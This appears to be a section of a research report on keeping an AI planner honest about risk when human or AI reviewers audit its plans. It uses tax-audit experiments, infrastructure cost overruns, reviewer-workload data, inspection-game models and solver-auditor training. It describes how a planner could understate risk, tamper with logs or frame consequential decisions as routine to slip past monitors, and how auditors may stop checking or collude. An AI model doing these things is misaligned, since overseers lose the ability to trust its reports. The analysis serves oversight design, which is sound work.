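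Rare failures remain rare in a simulation. In the shopping task, one simulated purchase revealed whether a product had the feature. But a reviewer who watches one simulated migration with a 1% risk of data loss will see no loss 99% of the time. To reveal the risk, the simulator has to run hundreds of times or report a failure rate directly, and that rate is only as good as its model of rare failures. Liang and colleagues' results are good evidence that rating advice before its consequences appear can reward false claims, but not that simulation can correct a stated risk of 0.1%.

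Real outcomes have a different drawback, because training a planner on the final result of a long task brings back the incentive for multi-step tricks that Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to remove. For example, the planner could gain by tampering with the logs that would later show whether data had gone missing. Simulated outcomes avoid this problem as long as the planner can't interfere with the simulator.

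### Taxpayers who wait for an audit

Laboratory experiments on tax suggest that delayed feedback can make people more honest. Kogler, Mittone and Kirchler (2016), in *Delayed feedback on tax audits affects compliance and fairness perceptions*, asked 126 students to pay tax in 22 rounds. In each round, the students learned their income, owed about 30% of it and decided how much to pay. The announced chance of an audit was about 15%, and anyone caught had to pay the missing tax plus a fine of the same amount. A student who hid 100 units of tax therefore gained 70 units on average.

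All students faced audits in the same three rounds, but half learned the results only after the last round. This group paid 69.5% of the tax due, compared with 50.6% for those who got results after each round. The gap widened over time, mainly because compliance fell among those with immediate feedback. The group with delayed feedback also rated the chance of an audit higher (4.2 versus 3.2 on a nine-point scale). Kogler and colleagues suggest that people give a rare event too much weight when they only have a description of it, and too little when they learn about it from experience.

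An earlier paper, *Uncertainty resolution in tax experiments* (Muehlbacher, Mittone and colleagues, 2012), tested a longer delay. In its experiment, 52 students owed €6 in tax on €20 they had earned by solving crosswords, with a one-in-six chance of an audit. Of the 27 who had to wait three weeks to learn whether they faced an audit, 16 (59%) paid in full, compared with 7 of the 25 (28%) who found out immediately. Theory allowed for either result, because people may care less about a distant fine or may pay in full to avoid weeks of dread. Dread seems to have mattered more here, although the sample is small and the announced date may have made the audit hard to forget.

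Neither explanation fits a planner that learns only from training updates. It doesn't dread a future audit, and if all penalties came at the end, training would reinforce understatement until then. The students with immediate feedback are a closer parallel to it, because they could learn from experience that most false reports went unpunished. Their falling compliance is a reason to make penalties frequent rather than to delay them.

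### Cost estimates for public works

A low cost estimate helps promoters of public works get a project approved, much as a low risk estimate can help an AI planner get a plan approved. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the final construction costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries with the estimates available when governments decided to build them. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects and were 28% higher on average. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Estimates had not become more accurate over 70 years.

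Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that honest forecasters would overestimate costs about as often as they underestimated them, and that their errors would shrink with experience. Since neither happened, they conclude that lying is the best explanation. They also cite interviews by Martin Wachs in which planners and engineers admitted adjusting forecasts to get projects started. But they acknowledge that they haven't conclusively proved that lying is the main cause, because they didn't investigate the forecasters' intentions.

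If this account of the incentives is right, visible outcomes aren't enough to keep forecasters honest. The final costs of these projects became known, but forecasters generally faced no significant penalty for excessive optimism. In the basic condition, w stays close to zero unless whoever made the estimate bears the penalty.

Their argument that overruns come from lying has a statistical weakness. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) point out in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that unbiased estimates also lead to overruns if governments prefer projects that look cheap. Suppose two projects would each cost 100, and each estimate is equally likely to be 80 or 120. If the government builds the one with the lower estimate, that estimate averages 90, so the project costs 10 more than expected on average. Nobody discovers the overestimates on rejected projects, because those projects are never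 built. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deception happens, but they show that an average overrun doesn't prove it.

The same effect could lead a developer to penalise an honest planner by mistake. If the planner's risk estimates vary by chance, reviewers will approve more of the plans with low estimates, and those plans will turn out worse than estimated. Approval during training would also reinforce the readings of the evidence that led to the low estimates, so the planner could learn optimism from chance errors. To distinguish chance errors from learned optimism, the developer should compare estimates with outcomes for a random sample of all plans, including some that reviewers rejected, in simulation if necessary.

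Other critics blame cost overruns on changes to the projects. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, dispute both the methods and the conclusions of the 2002 study. In Forster (2018), *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, they call the study's choice between error and lying a false dichotomy and say its sample is unrepresentative. They also cite 836 Australian projects, of which 66% came in on or under budget. Flyvbjerg replied that scope changes are not the root cause, because planners keep underestimating how much projects will change. He added that a later sample of 2,062 projects confirmed the original results. This reply stresses biased judgement, whereas the 2002 study rejected optimism as a primary cause.

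The size of the overrun also depends on which estimate it is measured from. In *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, Eliasson (2024) followed 292 Swedish investments and found that costs rose mainly during planning. Estimates for projects that moved from early to late planning grew by an average of 28% between one national plan and the next, but final costs were only about 7% above the estimate at the go-ahead. The government rarely cancelled a project once it had entered the national plan, so in effect it chose projects using the early, uncertain estimates.

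These studies don't establish how much of the underestimation was deliberate. Scope changes can also cause false alarms about a planner. If the client adds two databases after approval, the final downtime is no longer a fair test of the original estimate. The developer should compare the actual downtime with what the planner would have estimated for the larger job.

Eliasson also cites research on Norwegian projects where having outside experts check the initial cost estimates greatly reduced overruns. Such checks can correct an estimate before it is approved, without waiting for the final cost.

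## What keeps reviewers checking: workload and their own incentives

The basic model treats the audit rate as a number the developer sets. In practice, the rate depends on how many hours reviewers have, how many plans arrive, and whether reviewers gain anything by checking. All of these can change during training.

### More plans than hours

Suppose a team of reviewers has 40 hours a week for checks, and each check takes 15 minutes. The team can make 160 checks a week, which covers a quarter of the claims in 32 plans of 20 claims each. If the planner starts producing 64 plans a week and the team hires nobody, the audit rate falls to 12.5%. With the KL penalty from the earlier examples (β = 0.05 and a 10% starting rate), the optimal rate of understatement rises from about 25.5% to about 80%.

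The team could instead spend half as long on each check and still check a quarter of the claims. Hurrying deters the planner better than skipping checks if a hurried check exposes more than 37.5% of false claims and false alarms don't increase.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar strain on reviewers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the shared code. By April 2026, developers were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as much to review.

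The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that human reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment.

If a review with comments counted as a check, the audit rate would have fallen from 0.39 to 0.21. In the migration example, that drop would turn an incentive for honesty into an incentive to understate risk and raise the optimal rate of understatement from about 2% to 43%. The comparison is rough because a reviewer can read code carefully and have no comments.

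Reviewers did not seem to neglect AI-written code in particular. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments. The volume of work is therefore a more likely cause of the decline than indifference to AI code. Company policy also contributed, because late in the study the company began to let automated review approve some changes.

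Merge and revert rates stayed roughly stable, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that these measures miss many defects and incidents.

### Approval without checking

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Many users have also reduced the number of requests they see, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

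Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't checking. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, although testers who got through that many requests may have been less careful from the start.

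These percentages combine the chance that a person checks with the chance that the check exposes the danger, so they correspond to qd in the basic condition. With a penalty of 1.5 and no false alarms, the planner's expected penalty is about 0.20 at a 13.6% chance of exposure and about 0.08 at a 5% chance, both less than the approval gain of 0.3.

An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline in longer sessions. Anthropic published these results to support making the checker the default. The testers had no codebase of their own to protect. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the checker missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised.

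Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of permission requests. They evidently pay more attention to plans, though they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they checked its claims.

A reviewer who approves every plan without reading it gives an honest plan and one that understates risk the same reward, so the planner gains nothing by understating. If reviewers approve at least 97% of honest plans, understating risk can raise the approval rate by at most three percentage points. The incentive to understate risk is strongest when reviewers base their verdict on the planner's figures without checking them.

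Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. This approach is a sensible way to catch visible mistakes, but it works less well against a planner that understates risk, because a low risk figure makes a plan look normal.

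Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent. A position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, adds that relying on automation can erode the skills that oversight requires. It also warns of a feedback loop in which training on human feedback reinforces the effects of poor oversight. If both papers are right, an agent's success can lower both the audit rate and the reviewer's detection power.

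### Directing attention to consequential decisions

Reviewers with too little time can use a tool that points them to the decisions most worth checking. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for such tools from software projects and real conversations with programming agents. One part changes five documented behaviours in a program so that the existing tests still pass. Another gives an AI monitor 100 real sessions and asks it to find the decision that a user later objected to, without seeing the objection.

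They also developed a method that organises the evidence before the monitor reads it. A program extracts pieces of code or conversation, groups those that belong to the same activity, and links related activities, keeping a reference to each original source. Across eight models, the method made the monitor better at identifying decisions and locating evidence in most settings. On the real sessions, however, no model scored above 0.61 on any of three measures.

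Even an unreliable tool could save a reviewer a lot of time. Suppose it points to one claim in each migration plan and picks the data-loss claim 60% of the time. After the number of plans doubles, the team has an average of 2.5 checks per plan. If reviewers use one check on the tool's pick and choose the rest at random, they check the data-loss claim about 63% of the time, compared with 12.5% if all checks are random. The expected penalty becomes about 0.62, twice the approval gain.

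The 60% is an assumption, and training could reduce it. If the tool reads the planner's own description of its work, the planner can learn to describe a consequential decision as routine.

### Why honesty gives reviewers a reason to stop

Reviewers with plenty of time may still stop checking if they find nothing. Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to spend resources on an inspection.

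Suppose a reviewer chooses whether to check each claim. A check takes 15 minutes, and the reviewer values exposing a false claim as much as 150 minutes of free time, perhaps because it earns a bonus. If the planner understates risk in a share p of its claims and a check exposes 70% of false claims, checking a claim is worth 0.7 × 150 × p − 15 minutes on average, so the reviewer gains from checking only if p is above about 14.3%.

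The planner gains by understating risk when the audit rate is below the break-even rate of about 30.8%. If the reviewer checked everything, the planner would do best to be honest. But then the reviewer would have no reason to check. Once the reviewer stopped, the planner would do best to understate the risk in every claim, which would give the reviewer a reason to start checking again.

The game is in equilibrium only when neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Here that requires the planner to understate 14.3% of claims and the reviewer to check 30.8%. This is a mixed equilibrium, meaning that both sides vary their behaviour at random. If a check costs the reviewer c and exposing a false claim is worth g, the equilibrium is

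- audit rate: q* = b / ((d − f)wL)
- share understated: p* = c / (dg)

The penalty L appears only in the formula for the audit rate. With a larger penalty, fewer checks are enough to make the planner indifferent between being honest and understating risk, so the reviewer checks less and the planner is no more honest. The table shows this and some other changes.

| Change | Claims checked | Claims understated |
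|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 14.3% |
| Penalty doubles to 3 | 15.4% | 14.3% |
| Approval gain halves to 0.15 | 15.4% | 14.3% |
| Half the penalty is lost to delay | 61.5% | 14.3% |
| Detection rises from 70% to 90% | 23.5% | 11.1% |
| A check takes half as long | 30.8% | 7.1% |
| The reviewer's reward for a catch doubles | 30.8% | 7.1% |

When the audit rate is fixed, a larger penalty can substitute for better detection, and vice versa. When reviewers choose the audit rate, only better detection makes the planner more honest, because it makes each check more productive for the reviewer.

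The political scientist George Tsebelis drew the same conclusion about crime in *Penalty has no impact on crime* (1990), and Agarwal and colleagues call it the paradox of penalties. The paradox holds only if the reviewer notices how honest the planner is and responds to it. The penalty must also be large enough. In the migration example it must exceed about 0.46, because below that the planner would gain by understating even if the reviewer checked every claim. A KL penalty on the planner doesn't remove the paradox, because the reviewer still checks less whenever the share of false claims falls below one in seven.

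Agarwal and colleagues' summary of laboratory experiments reports that harsher punishment makes people inspect less, as predicted, but that potential offenders respond to it more than the equilibrium predicts. Economists and political scientists also disagree about how well the paradox holds when the same people meet repeatedly or when many people are involved.

### Commitment

If the developer commits to checking 32% of claims whatever the checks find, the planner does best by being honest every time. Reviewers then spend an average of 4.8 minutes per claim, only slightly more than the 4.6 minutes in the mixed equilibrium. A larger penalty also becomes useful again, because doubling it lets the developer commit to half as many checks.

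With the KL penalty from the earlier examples, cutting understatement to 1% takes more work, about 6.5 minutes per claim.

A commitment to check claims is hard to keep because, when it works, the checks find nothing and look like a waste of time. After hundreds of such checks, a manager will be tempted to give the reviewers other work. The developer can make the commitment harder to break by having a program choose which claims to check after the planner submits its plan, then withhold the verdict until reviewers record a result for each one. This ensures that someone opens each chosen claim, but that person may still not examine it carefully.

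Another option is to give the checks to someone with separate incentives. Agarwal and colleagues cite economic models in which an authority that can't bind itself to an inspection policy restores commitment by delegating inspections to a supervisor whom it pays separately. The supervisor may then collude with the people being inspected.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues studied what happens when both sides learn. In their basic model, a solver gives an aligned answer with probability p_align, and an auditor checks it with probability p_audit. The solver receives r_A if it passes or avoids an audit and r_M if an audit finds it misaligned. It also gains Ω from misaligned behaviour, which is similar to the planner's approval gain. The auditor receives r_catch for each catch, loses r_audit for every audit, and loses a further r_fp if the audited answer was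 aligned.

The solver is better off aligned when p_audit(r_A − r_M) exceeds Ω. The auditor is better off checking when r_catch − r_audit exceeds p_align(r_catch + r_fp). Setting both sides equal gives the mixed equilibrium:

- p_align = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)
- p_audit = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

Suppose Ω is 0.3 and the gap between r_A and r_M is 1.5. The auditor gains 1 for each catch, loses 0.1 for each audit and loses 0.5 for each false positive. The solver is then aligned 60% of the time, and the auditor checks 20% of answers. Doubling the gap to 3 halves the audit rate to 10% and leaves alignment at 60%.

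Training may not settle at this equilibrium, because the solver and auditor adjust gradually to each other and their behaviour can keep cycling. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose changing the rewards during training to keep the pair near the state the developer wants, in which the solver is aligned and needs few audits, even though that state isn't an equilibrium.

They tested the idea on programming problems, with copies of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder as solver and auditor. The solver wrote a program or abstained. The auditor then wrote one test meant to expose a bug, or abstained. Training had 80 rounds, each with 75 steps for the solver followed by 75 for the auditor.

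Before each round, a controller picked one of eight reward profiles. For example, some rewarded the solver more for abstaining, and others rewarded the auditor more for catching errors. After the round, the controller scored the pair on separate problems. A correct program that the auditor accepted scored 1, a caught error 0.5, an abstention 0.1, a false alarm −0.3, and an uncaught error −1. The controller favoured profiles that had recently scored well but kept trying the others.

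By the end, wrong programs made up 28.6% of the solver's outputs on held-out problems, down from 61.9% at the start. The share was 62.2% when the solver trained alone for the same number of steps, 60.8% with fixed rewards of 0 or 1 for each model, and 59.8% with a fixed default profile. Agarwal and colleagues call the improvement over the best of these baselines a 52% reduction in hallucinations, by which they mean wrong programs, not deliberate falsehoods.

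The adaptive solver achieved much of this by abstaining, and it tended to skip problems it would have got wrong. When the experimenters forced it to attempt those problems, 86% of its answers were wrong, compared with 58% across all problems. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, it gave a wrong program 56.75% of the time, compared with 84% under the 0-or-1 rewards. But it abstained so often there that it solved fewer problems in total, and its overall score was lower than the untrained model's.

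The fixed default profile failed because the auditor stopped checking, abstaining 99.7% of the time by round 46. The solver earned 0.1 whether it abstained or made an error that nobody caught, so without an active auditor it had no incentive to hold back a doubtful program.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the collapse to correct programs becoming common, which left the auditor with too little to find, as the inspection game predicts. That explanation is doubtful, because almost 60% of the solver's outputs on held-out problems were still wrong at the end. The auditor may instead have been bad at writing tests. It gained 1 for catching an error, lost 1 for rejecting a correct program and lost 2 for an unusable test, but it lost nothing if it abstained and missed an error.

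The experiment also doesn't show that the controller's choices caused the improvement. The controller used each of the eight profiles between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their value differed by less than 0.02. Rotating the profiles at random might have worked as well, but none of the baselines did that. The 0-or-1 rewards are a weak comparison for deterrence because they penalized the solver no more for a caught error than for an uncaught one. Each method also had only one training run.

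### Random review of what the auditor passes

Agarwal and colleagues also propose a way to keep an AI auditor flagging errors, though they haven't tested it. A more reliable judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share ρ of the rest. The random draw happens after the auditor decides, and neither the auditor nor the solver (the model that produces the answers) sees it. If the judge finds an error that the auditor passed, both models lose reward.

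Suppose an AI auditor flags 60% of the migration planner's false claims and 10% of its true ones, and ρ is 10%. The judge then sees 64% of false claims and 19% of true ones. If the judge is as accurate as the reviewer in the migration example, the pressure to understate is about −0.36. When 5% of claims are false, the judge reviews about 21% of all claims, fewer than if a quarter were checked at random.

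If the auditor stopped flagging claims, the judge would see only 10% of them and the pressure would rise to about 0.20. The random reviews alone wouldn't deter the planner, but they would expose the auditor's misses, which would give the auditor a reason to start flagging again. The developer has to correct for the uneven selection when estimating how many claims are false. With ρ at 10%, each claim that the auditor passed and the judge reviewed should count ten times.

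### Planted errors

When the planner is honest, the developer can give reviewers something to find by secretly replacing some true claims with false ones. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) analyses this kind of test. According to Agarwal and colleagues' summary, it shows that occasional deliberate violations can keep a monitor honest even when monitoring takes effort and only the monitor knows what it found.

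With the values in the inspection game, checking a claim is worth the reviewer's time only if the claim has at least a one-in-seven chance of being false. If the planner is completely honest, the developer would have to plant errors in almost three claims in every plan of 20 to reach that share. The developer can plant fewer by increasing the reviewer's reward for catching each one. If catching a planted error were worth 1,500 minutes to the reviewer instead of 150, one planted error in every 70 claims would be enough.

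Planted errors also let a developer see what reviewers miss. If a reviewer passes one of the planner's own false claims, nobody may ever find out, but the developer knows which claims it altered and can penalise the reviewer for missing them. Anthropic used its dangerous command in a similar way, but only to measure attention. A developer needs roughly 250 planted errors to estimate a catch rate of about 20% to within five percentage points.

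The altered claims have to resemble the planner's own understatements, or reviewers will learn to spot them and ignore everything else. Reviewers should also face a penalty for marking true claims false, or they could collect the reward by marking every claim false. The developer must correct the altered claims before anyone acts on the plan. The developer must also keep verdicts on altered plans out of the planner's training, because a reviewer who missed a planted error would otherwise reinforce a false claim.

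### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Some reviewers have a reason to approve false claims. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to commission environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported too much pollution could lose the client.

Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a different system in a field experiment with the state's environmental regulator. For a randomly chosen group of plants, auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and auditors later earned more for accurate readings. Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited polluted less. The new system combined several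 changes, so the experiment can't easily separate their effects.

In the inspection game, a reviewer who depends on the team under review for future work gains less from catching a false claim. Suppose the team that wants the migration approved also chooses its reviewer, and a reviewer who exposes a false claim loses future work worth 100 minutes. The net value of a catch falls from 150 minutes to 50, and the equilibrium share of understated claims rises from 14.3% to about 43%. If the lost work is worth more than about 129 minutes, the reviewer never gains by checking.

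An AI reviewer can have the same conflict of interest if its training rewards it for approving plans quickly or for pleasing the people who submit them. A developer could copy the Gujarat system by assigning reviewers at random, making their reward independent of the verdict, and having a second reviewer repeat some checks without seeing the first reviewer's result.

Repeating checks leaves reviewers less time for new ones. If a team with 40 hours repeats one check in ten, the share of claims it can check falls from 25% to about 22.7%. The repeats make up for this if they make reviewers careful enough to raise detection from 70% to above 76.5%.
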